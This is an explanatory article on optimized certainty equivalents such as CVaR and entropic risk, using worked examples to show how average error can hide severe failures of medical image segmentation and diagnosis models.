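# Optimized certainty equivalents and the control of worst-case errors in medical image diagnosis

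## Why average error can hide dangerous failures

An optimized certainty equivalent (OCE) is a risk measure, a rule that turns a distribution of losses into one number. The simplest OCE is the ordinary average. Others give large losses more weight by penalizing the part of a loss above a set amount more heavily. The best known of these, conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), is the mean loss over the worst share of cases. CVaR comes from finance, but in medical imaging the losses are a model's errors on patients' scans, and a large error can mean that the model missed almost all of a tumour.

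### From scores to a mask or a diagnosis

A segmentation model outlines a structure in a medical image, such as a polyp, a tumour or an organ. It gives every pixel (or voxel, in a three-dimensional scan) a score between 0 and 1, which is higher where the model estimates that a lesion is more likely. The threshold parameter λ sets the cutoff for the outline. The model marks every pixel whose score is at least 1 − λ, and the marked pixels form the mask. A pixel needs a score of at least 0.7 to enter the mask when λ = 0.3, but only 0.1 when λ = 0.9. Raising λ never shrinks the mask, so the model misses less of the lesion but marks more healthy tissue.

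A classification model gives one score for the whole image, or one for each disease it looks for, and a cutoff turns each score into a yes or a no. Basar, Seker and colleagues (2026), in *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system*, tested a product that checks chest X-rays for seven findings and flags each one whose score reaches the manufacturer's default of 0.50. Among 940 adults, it caught 91% of the visible fractures but only 64% of the visible cases of atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, so at the same cutoff it missed four times as large a share of atelectasis cases as of fractures.

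Developers cannot read a safe λ directly off the scores, even though the scores look like probabilities. Huang, Farzaneh and Simeone (2026), in *Optimized Certainty Equivalent Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets*, note that such models are typically miscalibrated, so a score of 0.9 need not mean that nine in ten such pixels belong to the lesion. Developers instead choose λ on a calibration set of labelled cases that they keep out of training and reserve for this purpose. The method assumes that calibration cases and future cases are exchangeable, which means that their joint distribution is the same in any order, so a future patient is no more likely to be the hard case than any patient in the calibration set. Adhikary, Chabi and Mastmeyer (2026), in *Bound-Aware Per-Organ Recall Risk Control for Multi-Organ CT Segmentation*, apply this assumption to whole cases rather than voxels, so a hundred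 scans count as a hundred observations even if they contain many millions of voxels.

### Two models with the same average

A loss is a number from 0 to 1 for how bad the model's output is on one patient's image, and higher is worse. Where a missed lesion is the main danger, the usual choice in segmentation is the false negative rate (FNR), the share of the true lesion's pixels that the mask leaves out. If Y is the true lesion and M the mask,

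FNR = 1 − |Y ∩ M| / |Y|,

where the bars count pixels. A lesion of 1,000 pixels and a mask that covers 950 of them give an FNR of 0.05. Healthy pixels inside the mask do not enter the formula, so a mask that covers the entire image has an FNR of 0. Anyone who limits the FNR has to keep an eye on the size of the mask too.

Each patient contributes one loss, and the losses of all the patients a model might meet make up its loss distribution. Take two segmentation models and the same twenty patients. Model A has an FNR of 0.05 in sixteen patients, 0.20 in three and 0.90 in one. Model B has an FNR of 0.115 in all twenty. The mean for Model A is

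(16 × 0.05 + 3 × 0.20 + 1 × 0.90) / 20 = 2.30 / 20 = 0.115,

which is exactly the mean for Model B. Yet one of Model A's patients has a lesion of which the mask shows only a tenth.

Sixteen of the twenty patients are better off with Model A, so Model B is not automatically the better choice. The choice depends on how harm grows with the missed share. If harm grew in proportion, both models would do the same total harm and the average would be a good summary. In practice, harm probably grows faster. A radiologist can correct a mask that is slightly too tight around the edge, but if the mask leaves out nearly the whole lesion, nobody may have a reason to look there. In *Beyond P-Values*, Chakraborty (2026) argues more generally that clinical harm concentrates in rare, severe errors. One example is models that predict death in intensive care, where extreme errors may affect fewer than 5% of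 patients and still sway decisions about escalating their treatment. The article is a perspective piece, and its figures on tail risk come from a simulation.

Measured losses can look much like Model A's. Adhikary and colleagues used 25 labelled CT scans at a time to set a cutoff for each organ, aiming to keep the expected FNR at or below 0.10. Under the more lenient of the two types of guarantee they compared, the mean FNR stayed below that limit, but for one organ 17.4% of cases exceeded it, and the worst gallbladder and right-kidney cases had an FNR close to 1.

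### Four meanings of "worst case"

People who ask about a model's worst case may have any of four quantities in mind.

The plainest is the largest single loss, which is 0.90 for Model A.

Value-at-risk (VaR) at level β is a quantile, the smallest value such that at least a fraction β of the losses are at or below it. With twenty patients and β = 0.9, VaR is the eighteenth-smallest loss, which is 0.20 for Model A. It would stay the same if the worst patient's FNR rose from 0.90 to 1 or fell to 0.21, because VaR depends only on where the tail begins. At β = 0.8, Model A even looks safer than Model B, with a VaR of 0.05 against 0.115.

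CVaR at level β is the mean loss over the worst 1 − β share of cases. With twenty patients and β = 0.9, the worst tenth is two patients, so Model A's CVaR is (0.90 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.55. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026) estimates CVaR from a sample of N losses by averaging the largest (1 − β)N losses, with that number rounded up.

Many texts, including Chakraborty's, define CVaR as the mean of all losses at or above VaR. This is correct for a continuous distribution but can be wrong for a small sample. In the example, four patients have an FNR of 0.20 or more, and their mean of 0.375 describes the worst fifth of patients, not the worst tenth. Krokhmal, Uryasev and Palmquist, in *Portfolio optimization with conditional value-at-risk objective and constraints*, give the general rule that CVaR is a weighted average of VaR and the losses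 beyond it. Here, one patient lies beyond VaR and makes up half of the worst tenth. The other half is at VaR, so CVaR is again 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.55. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* derives the measure's properties for distributions in which single values have positive probability, as they do in any finite sample.

The remaining quantity is the mean loss in the worst-served patient group. Suppose that five of the twenty patients have small lesions, and that Model A's FNRs for them are 0.90, 0.20, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05. Their mean is 0.25, against 0.07 for the other fifteen. A split by sex or scanner would give different numbers, so the measure means little unless the groups are specified. It also needs a minimum group size, because otherwise a single patient could count as a group and the measure would equal the largest individual loss. *Beyond Metadata*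 (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) takes the highest mean loss among groups that contain at least a set share of the patients.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean FNR | 0.115 | 0.115 |
| Largest FNR | 0.90 | 0.115 |
| VaR at β = 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.115 |
| CVaR at β = 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.115 |
| Mean FNR, five patients with small lesions | 0.25 | 0.115 |

CVaR does not require a list of patient groups. Löhr and colleagues observe that a large enough mass of high losses enters the tail whether it is spread over many patients or concentrated on one kind of patient whom the model systematically mishandles. This is useful when hospital records are sparse, but a hospital cannot tell from a CVaR of 0.55 which patients it should worry about.

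For a yes-or-no diagnosis, CVaR gives no information beyond the average loss. If the loss is 1 for a missed disease and 0 otherwise, and the model misses a share p, then CVaR at level β is p / (1 − β), capped at 1. Two classifiers with the same miss rate therefore have the same CVaR at every level. Only a breakdown by group, or a loss that grades misses by seriousness, can distinguish them.

### Why the largest possible loss makes a poor target

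Data alone can hardly ever establish a limit on the largest loss that any future patient could suffer, though a hospital might reasonably want one. For any useful λ, a scan may exist on which the model scores every lesion pixel below the cutoff, which makes the FNR on that scan 1. Huang and colleagues therefore take 1 as the largest possible FNR at every λ. A mask that covers the whole image would miss no lesion pixels, but it would be useless.

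Adding calibration cases cannot push the bound below 1 without an assumption about the patients not yet seen, for instance that no lesion is fainter than a certain level. Suppose that a model fails completely on one patient in a thousand. A calibration set of 800 cases, the size that Huang and colleagues use for polyp images, has a 0.999^800, or about 45%, chance of containing no such patient. A larger set would probably include one, but it could still miss a rarer failure.

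Rare cases missing from the sample affect CVaR far less than they affect the largest loss. A total failure on one patient in a thousand can raise CVaR at β = 0.9 by at most 0.001 / 0.1 = 0.01, because such patients make up only a hundredth of the worst tenth. As β approaches 1, CVaR averages over a smaller share of the worst cases and approaches the largest loss, so it becomes more sensitive to cases the sample lacks.

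### Failures that good averages hid

The classic demonstration concerns pneumothorax, air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examines a model trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. Its area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a random diseased image scores higher than a random healthy one, was 0.87 for this condition. A radiologist reviewing the errors noticed that many of the missed patients had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat a pneumothorax. After the team labelled the drains, the AUC was 0.94 for patients with one and 0.77 for patients without. Four in five pneumothoraces in the test set had a drain, so the overall AUC mostly reflected patients whom doctors had already treated and hid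 the model's worse performance on untreated patients, whose condition can be fatal. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues use the term hidden stratification for data that contain unrecognized subsets of cases that affect a model's performance and its clinical consequences.

Commercial products show the same pattern. *Subgroup Performance of a Commercial Digital Breast Tomosynthesis Model* (Brown-Mulry, Isaac and colleagues, 2025) tested Lunit's breast-screening product on 163,449 examinations, including 1,368 with a cancer that screening had found. At the commercial cutoff of 0.10 (λ = 0.9 in the notation above), the model detected 73% of the cancers overall, but only 55% of the non-invasive ones compared with 83% of the invasive ones. Performance did not differ significantly by race, ethnicity or age, so a routine demographic check would not have revealed this weakness. Non-invasive cancers are less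 immediately dangerous, but 44% of the missed cancers were invasive. Lunit co-funded the study and some of its staff co-wrote the paper, which makes the unfavorable result easier to believe.

In both studies, somebody knew which label to add. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, looked for groups that nobody had labeled. They trained a model to recognize an enlarged heart on chest X-rays, then used an algorithm to sort the 22,281 test images into fifteen clusters based on the model's predictions and image features from a separate general-purpose model. Sensitivity (the share of diseased patients whom the model catches) ranged from 0.39 to 0.60 across groups defined by recorded attributes such as age, sex and X-ray projection, but from 0.10 to 0.98 across the clusters. The cluster with the lowest sensitivity, in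 which men with a high body mass index were over-represented, had an accuracy of 0.89, slightly above the overall accuracy of 0.87, because most of its patients were healthy and the model correctly classified them as healthy.

Part of that spread is an artefact of the method. The algorithm clustered images using the model's own predictions, so a cluster that the model tends to score low will almost automatically show low sensitivity. Poor performance on a cluster also doesn't always mean missed disease. An earlier study of skin lesions, *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2025), found a cluster of 738 images on which the classifier was right only 5% of the time, but 721 of those lesions were benign, so nearly all of the errors were false alarms.

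In segmentation, the loss itself can hide failures. *Lesion Overlap Ranks PET Segmentation Models* (Kataria, Sabin and colleagues, 2026) studied tumour outlines on whole-body PET scans of 489 patients. The winner of a recent public competition reached a median Dice score of 0.83, where 1 means perfect overlap between mask and truth. Yet it missed 54.9% of lesions smaller than 15 mm, compared with 8.8% of those above 30 mm, and two thirds of the patients had at least one lesion that it missed completely. The miss rate may be higher on new patients, because the model's pretraining included these scans, but some of the smallest "lesions" may be stray fragments of the reference labels. For the median patient, the missed lesions made up 0.3% of the total tumour volume. A patient with several large tumours and one undetected small one can therefore have an FNR close to 0, and no risk measure applied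 to the FNR, including CVaR, will reveal that miss.

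## How an optimized certainty equivalent is defined and computed

The average and CVaR are both special cases of one formula. For a loss X, the optimized certainty equivalent is

OCE(X) = inf over t of { t + E[φ(X − t)] },

where E is the average over patients and "inf", short for infimum, is the lowest value that the expression can reach or approach. The number t is the reserve, an amount of loss that counts at face value for everyone. The disutility function φ turns the rest of each patient's loss, X − t, into a penalty. If a patient's loss is below the reserve, X − t is negative and the penalty is zero or negative.

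Model A from the twenty-patient example illustrates the procedure. Its FNR is 0.05 in sixteen patients, 0.20 in three and 0.90 in one. Let φ(x) = 10 × max(x, 0), so that the penalty is ten times the amount by which the loss exceeds the reserve, and zero if the loss is below the reserve.

| Reserve t | Average loss above t | Total: t + 10 × that average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.115 | 1.15 |
| 0.05 | 0.065 | 0.70 |
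| 0.20 | 0.035 | 0.55 |
| 0.50 | 0.020 | 0.70 |
| 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 |

The total is lowest at a reserve of 0.20, so the OCE is 0.55. This is the CVaR at β = 0.9, which equals the average over the two worst patients. A badly chosen reserve can only make the total too high, because the OCE is the minimum. Fixing t before seeing the data therefore still gives a valid upper bound on the risk.

### What the conditions on φ are for

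*Conformal Risk Training* (Yeh, Christianson and colleagues, 2025) requires φ to be nondecreasing, closed and convex, with φ(0) = 0 and a subgradient of 1 at zero.

Convexity means that each equal increase in leftover loss adds at least as much penalty as the one before. It also makes the total a convex function of t, so any local minimum is also the global minimum. The nondecreasing condition ensures that a larger leftover loss never gets a smaller penalty. Without it, a model could lower its measured risk by doing worse on some patients.

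The two conditions at zero fix the scale of φ. A convex function can have a kink at zero, with a steeper slope on the right than on the left, so the slope condition requires only that 1 lie between the two slopes. In the worked example they are 0 and 10. Together with convexity, the two conditions imply that φ(x) ≥ x for every x. The total is then at least t + E[X − t] = E[X], so an OCE is never below the mean. If φ(x) were 2x, the total would be 2E[X] − t, which decreases without bound as t grows, and the formula would give minus infinity.

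Model B's FNR is 0.115 in all twenty patients. A reserve of 0.115 leaves nothing to penalize, and the total cannot fall below the mean, so every OCE of Model B is 0.115. VaR is not an OCE, because it can fall below the mean. At β = 0.8, Model A has a VaR of 0.05 but a mean FNR of 0.115.

Closedness rules out a φ that jumps to a higher value at the edge of the range where it is finite. This matters only if φ can be infinite, because a convex function with finite values everywhere has no jumps. For example, φ may be 0 for inputs up to zero and infinite for positive inputs. The reserve must then cover every patient's loss, so the smallest possible reserve is the largest loss, 0.90 for Model A.

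*Learning Bounds for Risk-sensitive Learning* (2020) splits φ into the loss itself and an excess, φ(x) = x + ψ(x), where ψ is never negative. The reserve then cancels outside ψ:

OCE(X) = E[X] + inf over t of E[ψ(X − t)].

Every OCE is therefore the average loss plus a penalty for spread. In the worked example, the penalty is 0.55 − 0.115 = 0.435, nearly four times the average loss.

### From uncertain income to uncertain loss

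Aharon Ben-Tal and Marc Teboulle introduced the optimized certainty equivalent in 1986 in *Expected Utility, Penalty Functions, and Duality in Stochastic Nonlinear Programming*, which is about optimization problems whose constraints depend on chance. They replaced the random part of such a problem with its certainty equivalent, the sure amount a person would value as highly as the uncertain one. The resulting problem included a penalty for violating the constraints on average.

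Their version concerns income. *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* (2023) explains it through a person who expects an uncertain income Y and may consume an amount η today. The rest, Y − η, has utility u(Y − η), where u is concave, so each extra unit of income adds less. The plan has a present value of η + E[u(Y − η)], and the OCE is the value under the best plan:

S(Y) = sup over η of { η + E[u(Y − η)] },

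where "sup" is the highest value that the expression can reach or approach. The word "optimized" refers to this choice of η.

A loss is a negative income, so Y becomes −X. A high value should mean a low risk, so the sign of the result changes as well. Ben-Tal and Teboulle (2007), in *An Old-New Concept of Convex Risk Measures*, made this second change when they connected their idea with newer work on risk measures. The algebra takes one line:

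−S(−X) = inf over η of { −η − E[u(−X − η)] }.

Writing t for −η and φ(x) for −u(−x) gives the loss formula, and the concave u becomes a convex φ.

Blier-Wong, Lauzier and Van Oosten (2026), in *An axiomatic foundation for optimized certainty equivalents*, describe the loss version as a payment problem. A decision maker pays a reserve t in advance, suffers disutility from whatever the payment does not cover, and picks the t with the smallest total cost. When a hospital evaluates a segmentation model, t is only a step in the calculation, because the hospital pays nothing in advance. For CVaR, however, the value of t is also useful.

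### Finding the best reserve

Trying reserves one by one is slow, and where φ is smooth a little calculus replaces it. Raising t by a small amount h adds h to the total and lowers the average penalty by about h × E[φ′(X − t)], where φ′ is the slope of φ. The total stops falling when the two balance:

E[φ′(X − t)] = 1.

Because the total is convex in t, any t that satisfies this equation is a best reserve. Where φ has a kink, t is best if the average of the left-hand slopes is at most 1 and the average of the right-hand slopes is at least 1.

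| Risk measure | φ(x) | Best reserve, Model A | Value, Model A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | x | any | 0.115 |
| Mean plus one variance | x + x² | 0.115 | 0.150 |
| Entropic risk, γ = 3 | (exp(3x) − 1) / 3 | 0.222 | 0.222 |
| CVaR, β = 0.9 | 10 × max(x, 0) | 0.20 | 0.55 |

For the mean, the slope is 1 everywhere, so every reserve t satisfies the condition and gives the same total, t + E[X − t] = E[X].

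### Conditional value-at-risk

The disutility function for CVaR at level β is φ(x) = max(x, 0) / (1 − β). Its slope is 0 below the reserve and 1/(1 − β) above it, so the condition for the best reserve becomes

P(X > t) ≤ 1 − β ≤ P(X ≥ t),

where P is the share of patients. VaR satisfies this by its definition. At β = 0.9, one of Model A's twenty patients has an FNR above 0.20 and four have an FNR of at least 0.20, and the required 10% lies between those shares of 5% and 20%. With VaR as the reserve, the formula gives

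CVaR = VaR + E[max(X − VaR, 0)] / (1 − β) = 0.20 + 10 × 0.035 = 0.55.

Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999) derived this minimization formula for investment portfolios in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*. An analyst can use it to calculate CVaR without first finding VaR, which the minimization also produces. Their proof assumed a continuous loss distribution. They removed that assumption in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, so the formula also holds for twenty patients with tied losses.

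The best reserve need not be unique. At β = 0.95, every reserve from 0.20 to 0.90 gives Model A a total of 0.90, and VaR is the lower end of that interval. VaR and CVaR can therefore be far apart at the same level. Here VaR is 0.20 and CVaR is 0.90.

Because CVaR is a weighted average of VaR and the losses beyond it, the tail does not have to be a whole number of patients. At β = 0.93, the worst 7% of twenty patients is 1.4 patients, so the CVaR is (1 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.20) / 1.4 = 0.70. The common shortcut of rounding the tail up to two patients would give 0.55.

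Misunderstanding what the level means is a more serious source of error. *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Optimized Certainty Equivalent Risk Control* (2026) defines the level as the size of the tail, so its CVaR at level 0.1 is the mean over the worst tenth, which is CVaR at β = 0.9 in the notation used here. A reader who mistook that 0.1 for β would average over the worst 90% of patients and get 0.122 for Model A instead of 0.55.

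A hospital might want to average the CVaRs for the worst tenth and the worst fifth of its patients. Blier-Wong and colleagues show that an average of CVaRs at different levels is not an OCE, because each level generally needs its own reserve and the OCE formula has only one. The hospital can instead limit the CVaR at each level separately.

### Entropic risk

Entropic risk uses the exponential disutility function φ(x) = (exp(γx) − 1) / γ, where a larger γ means more aversion to large losses. The slope is exp(γx), and the condition E[exp(γ(X − t))] = 1 has the solution

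t = (1/γ) log E[exp(γX)].

At this reserve the average penalty is (1 − 1)/γ = 0, so the entropic risk equals the best reserve, t.

For Model A with γ = 3, the exponentials are 1.162 for an FNR of 0.05, 1.822 for 0.20 and 14.880 for 0.90. Their average over the twenty patients is

(16 × 1.162 + 3 × 1.822 + 14.880) / 20 = 1.947.

The natural logarithm of 1.947 is 0.666, and a third of that is 0.222. The worst patient's penalty is about 2.21. The other nineteen patients all have losses below the reserve, so their penalties are negative and together cancel the worst patient's penalty exactly.

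Entropic risk therefore depends on every patient's FNR, whereas CVaR is unaffected by changes among patients who stay below VaR. If the FNR of the sixteen easy patients rose from 0.05 to 0.10, the mean would rise from 0.115 to 0.155 and the entropic risk from 0.222 to 0.247, but CVaR at β = 0.9 would stay at 0.55.

The parameter γ is harder to explain to a clinician than β. It depends on the units of the loss, so γ = 3 for an FNR between 0 and 1 corresponds to γ = 0.03 for an FNR in percent. With γ = 3, a patient whose lesion the model misses entirely counts about twenty times as much in the average of exponentials as one whose lesion it finds in full.

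### Mean plus variance

Let φ(x) = x + κx², where κ ≥ 0 sets the price of spread. The slope is 1 + 2κx, and its average is 1 when E[X − t] = 0, so the best reserve is the mean. As *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) confirms by putting this reserve back into the formula, the result is

E[X] + κ Var(X).

Model A's variance is 0.035, so with κ = 1 its value is 0.150.

This φ violates the condition that it be nondecreasing, because its slope is negative for x below −1/(2κ). A worse model can therefore receive a better score. With κ = 2, a model that misses the whole lesion in eighteen of twenty patients and nothing in the other two has a mean loss of 0.9 and a variance of 0.09, so it scores 1.08. A model that misses the whole lesion in all twenty patients has a mean loss of 1 and no variance, so it gets a lower, and so better, score of 1.

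Yeh and colleagues list mean-variance among the OCEs even though their definition requires a nondecreasing φ. Blier-Wong and colleagues avoid this inconsistency by allowing any convex φ that satisfies φ(0) = 0, φ(x) ≥ x and some technical conditions. They reserve the name "standard OCE" for the nondecreasing case, which excludes mean-variance.

*Regret Bounds for Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2023) gives a simple repair, a utility function that follows the quadratic up to its peak and stays flat afterwards. In terms of losses, φ equals −1/(4κ) for every x below −1/(2κ). With κ = 2, the model that fails on eighteen patients now scores 0.986, below the score of 1 for the model that fails on everyone. For losses between 0 and 1, the repaired measure still equals mean plus κ times variance whenever the mean is at most 1/(2κ). Model A's mean is well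 below this limit at κ = 1, so its value is still 0.150.

Absolute deviations can replace squared ones. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* includes φ(x) = x + κ|x|, which is nondecreasing if κ is at most 1. The best reserve for this φ is the median, which is 0.05 for Model A. At κ = 1, the value is the mean plus the mean absolute deviation from the median, or 0.115 + 0.065 = 0.18. This is also Model A's CVaR at β = 0.5, because x + |x| equals 2 × max(x, 0).

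### From the mean to the maximum

CVaR and entropic risk both run from the mean to the largest loss as their parameters rise. For Model A, CVaR takes these values:

| β | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR | 0.115 | 0.18 | 0.375 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

At β = 0.95 the tail contains only one patient, so CVaR equals the maximum there and at every higher β. In a sample of n patients, CVaR equals the maximum whenever 1 − β ≤ 1/n. A hospital that computes CVaR at β = 0.99 from a hundred scans is therefore measuring only its worst scan.

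Entropic risk moves more gradually:

| γ | near 0 | 1 | 3 | 10 | 30 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropic risk | 0.115 | 0.137 | 0.222 | 0.601 | 0.800 | 0.870 |

For small γ, entropic risk is close to the mean plus γ/2 times the variance. For Model A, this approximation gives 0.133 at γ = 1, against a true value of 0.137. At γ = 3 it gives 0.168 against 0.222, because the variance does not capture how lopsided the losses are. For large γ, the worst patient dominates the average of exponentials, and the entropic risk is about 0.90 − log(20)/γ, which approaches the largest loss, 0.90, without reaching it. Mean-variance has no such ceiling, and its value for Model A exceeds the largest loss once κ is above about 22.

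At a γ of about 8.5, Model A's entropic risk is 0.55, equal to its CVaR at β = 0.9, but the two measures need not be equal for other models. A third model might have an FNR of 0.05 in eighteen patients and 0.55 in two. Its CVaR at β = 0.9 is also 0.55, because this is the mean of the two worst losses. Its entropic risk at γ = 8.5 is only 0.29, because neither of those two patients has a loss close to Model A's 0.90.

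## What the properties of these measures mean for patients

CVaR and entropic risk can rank the same two models differently, so a hospital that wants to limit one of these measures needs a reason for its choice. Mathematicians compare risk measures by their properties, most of which they developed for financial losses. Each property also has a meaning for patients, and for OCEs each can be proved from the formula in a line or two.

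### Five properties of the formula

Monotonicity means that a model that does at least as well as another on every patient never gets a worse score. If X ≤ Y for every patient and φ is nondecreasing, then φ(X − t) ≤ φ(Y − t) at every reserve t. The total for X is therefore never above the total for Y at the same t, so the minimum over t is never higher for X either. Threshold tuning relies on this property. Raising λ never increases any patient's FNR, so it never increases a monotone measure of the FNR, and once some λ meets a risk limit, every higher λ meets it too.

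Mean-variance lacks this property, as the example with κ = 2 showed, so a higher λ can worsen its score. Suppose a model misses every lesion entirely, and raising λ makes it find the lesions completely in half of the patients. At κ = 3, the score rises from 1 to 0.5 + 3 × 0.25 = 1.25, although no patient is worse off.

Adding a constant c to every patient's loss adds c to an OCE, because raising the reserve t by c as well leaves every leftover loss X − t unchanged. Finance texts call this property cash additivity, since c is a sum of money there. It means that a model with an FNR of c in every patient has an OCE of c. Model A's CVaR of 0.55 is therefore as bad as an FNR of 0.55 in every patient, and a hospital can state its risk limit α in units of FNR.

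Law invariance means that an OCE depends only on how often each loss occurs, because the losses enter the formula only through averages over patients. No patient counts for more because of who they are, which is fair, but random and systematic failures with the same distribution of losses also get the same score. A hospital that considers some misses worse than others, such as missed fast-growing tumours, has to assign them a larger loss.

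Convexity in outcomes concerns losses averaged patient by patient. For any share w between 0 and 1,

OCE(wX + (1 − w)Y) ≤ w OCE(X) + (1 − w) OCE(Y).

The inequality follows from the convexity of φ when the reserve for the mixture is the average of the best reserves for X and Y, weighted by the same shares. Suppose that a second model has the same losses as Model A, except that two patients' FNRs, 0.90 and 0.05, are swapped. If each model outlines half of every lesion, both patients have an FNR of 0.475, and CVaR at β = 0.9 falls from 0.55 to 0.475. VaR is not convex, and at β = 0.95 it rises from 0.20 for each model alone to 0.475 for the combination. The inequality does not apply to averaging the models' pixel scores, which can produce a mask with a higher FNR than either model's own.

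Concavity in probabilistic mixtures means that if two clinics pool their patients, the OCE of the pool is at least the average of the clinics' own OCEs, weighted by their numbers of patients. This is because the whole pool has to share one reserve, whereas each clinic alone can use its own best reserve. Pooling therefore cannot make tail risk look lower than the groups' weighted average, but it can hide a high risk in one group. Model A's CVaR at β = 0.9 is 0.90 for the five patients with small lesions and 0.20 for the other fifteen. The pooled CVaR is 0.55, which is above the weighted average of 0.375 but far below the 0.90 for small lesions.

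### Convex and coherent risk measures

A convex risk measure is monotone, cash additive and convex in outcomes. It is also coherent if it is positively homogeneous, meaning that multiplying every loss by a positive number multiplies the risk by the same number. CVaR is coherent, entropic risk is convex but not coherent, and mean-variance is neither. If retraining halved every FNR of Model A, its CVaR at β = 0.9 would also halve, from 0.55 to 0.275, but its entropic risk at γ = 3 would fall by almost two thirds, from 0.222 to 0.076.

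The term "coherent" is used in more than one sense. Grechuk, Malandii and colleagues (2026), in *The Risk Quadrangle in Optimization*, report a proposal by Rockafellar to call monotone convex measures "coherent in the general sense" whether or not they scale with the loss. The stricter sense requires them to scale, which leaves little choice among OCEs. Blier-Wong and colleagues prove that the only OCEs with a nondecreasing φ that scale with the loss are the mean, CVaR, the largest loss, and blends of the mean with one CVaR or with the largest loss.

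### An OCE as the worst patient mix

Every OCE can also be written as a worst case over patient populations. Give each patient a weight Q, with an average of 1 over all patients. A weight of 2 means that patients like this one become twice as common. Next, define the convex conjugate of φ,

φ*(q) = sup over x of { qx − φ(x) }.

By this definition, φ(x) ≥ qx − φ*(q) for every x and q. Setting x = X − t and q = Q, averaging over patients and adding t gives

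t + E[φ(X − t)] ≥ t + E[Q(X − t)] − E[φ*(Q)] = E[QX] − E[φ*(Q)].

The reserve cancels because the weights average 1. The inequality holds for every reserve, so the OCE is at least as large as the right-hand side for any choice of weights. The two sides are equal if t is the best reserve and each patient's weight is the slope φ′(X − t), because these slopes average exactly 1 at the best reserve. (Where φ has a kink, some slope between the left and right ones works.) Therefore

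OCE(X) = max over Q of { E[QX] − E[φ*(Q)] }.

This is the dual form. E[QX] is the expected loss in the reweighted population. The penalty E[φ*(Q)] is a divergence, which is never negative and is zero when all weights are 1.

| Risk measure | Penalty on the weights | Worst weights for Model A at an FNR of 0.05, 0.20 and 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | infinite unless all weights are 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| CVaR, β = 0.9 | zero for weights from 0 to 10, infinite otherwise | 0, 3.33, 10 |
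| Entropic risk, γ = 3 | E[Q log Q] / 3 | 0.60, 0.94, 7.64 |

CVaR at level β caps the increase in any patient's weight at a factor of 1/(1 − β), which is tenfold at β = 0.9. In the worst mix for Model A, the patient with an FNR of 0.90 is ten times as common and the three patients at 0.20 get the remaining weight, so the expected loss is 0.55. Entropic risk has no cap but penalizes large weights. Its worst mix has an expected loss of 0.396, and subtracting a penalty of 0.174 gives 0.222. Some training methods also give badly served patients more weight.

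The weights describe a real population only if none of them is negative, and monotonicity ensures this. Grechuk and colleagues call monotonicity a "watershed requirement" for this reason. In the mean-variance example with κ = 3, the patients whom the higher λ rescued would get a weight of −2. The algebra still works, and *Cash-invariant hull representation of divergence preferences* (2026) extends the dual form to such non-monotone cases, but the weights no longer describe a real population.

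### What a CVaR limit guarantees for groups

CVaR is an upper bound on the mean loss of any group that makes up a share p of all patients, with p at least 1 − β. This follows from the dual form if each member of the group has a weight of 1/p and everyone else has a weight of 0. The weights average 1 and none exceeds 1/(1 − β), so CVaR's penalty is zero. CVaR is therefore at least the expected loss under these weights, which is the group's mean loss.

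If CVaR at β = 0.9 is at most α, then the mean loss is at most α in every group that makes up at least 10% of patients. These groups do not have to be specified in advance, so they can include women, patients scanned on an old machine, older women scanned on an old machine, and groups that nobody has thought of. The same bound holds at a new hospital if no kind of patient is more than ten times as common there and the model's losses for each kind stay the same.

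For a continuous loss distribution, CVaR equals the highest mean loss among groups of the required size. In a small sample it can be higher, because groups consist of whole patients. For example, Model A's CVaR at β = 0.93 is 0.70, but a group that makes up at least 7% of twenty patients has at least two members, and the highest mean loss for such a group is 0.55. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026), a paper about AI agents that uses the same mathematics, notes this exception. A limit on CVaR still bounds the mean loss of every group of the required size.

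The guarantee weakens quickly for smaller groups. If a group's share p is below 1 − β, its members can make up only part of the tail, and the bound on their mean loss becomes α(1 − β)/p. With α = 0.10 and β = 0.9, the mean FNR could be 0.20 for a group that makes up 5% of patients and 0.50 for one that makes up 2%. For a group of 1%, such as patients with a rare cancer, the bound is 1, so the model could miss all of their lesions. Even in large groups, the bound applies only to the mean, and an individual patient's loss can be much higher.

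The bound can also be too high for groups that a hospital can name, because the worst tenth includes patients who had bad luck with a single scan. *PAC-Bayesian Bounds on Constrained f-Entropic Risk Measures* (2025) includes a version of CVaR that averages the loss within each named group and then caps the weights of the groups. If the groups are small lesions and all other lesions, Model A's value at β = 0.9 is 0.25, the mean loss for small lesions, instead of 0.55. However, this version does not protect groups that have not been named.

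Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024) propose a compromise in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*. They predict each patient's expected loss from recorded attributes and take the CVaR of the predictions. They tried this on models that choose the dose of warfarin, a blood thinner whose correct dose can vary tenfold between patients. In data on 4,788 patients, the loss in the worst 5% was up to six times the average. Linear regression did about as well in this tail as three other models, including two more flexible ones, so its poor tail performance was no reason to switch to a more complex model.

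### The coin toss that singles out OCEs

Some measures that are not OCEs also have all five properties, such as an average of two CVaRs at different levels. In November 2026, Blier-Wong and colleagues supplied the further condition needed to distinguish OCEs from these measures and named it Fair-Coin Compensation.

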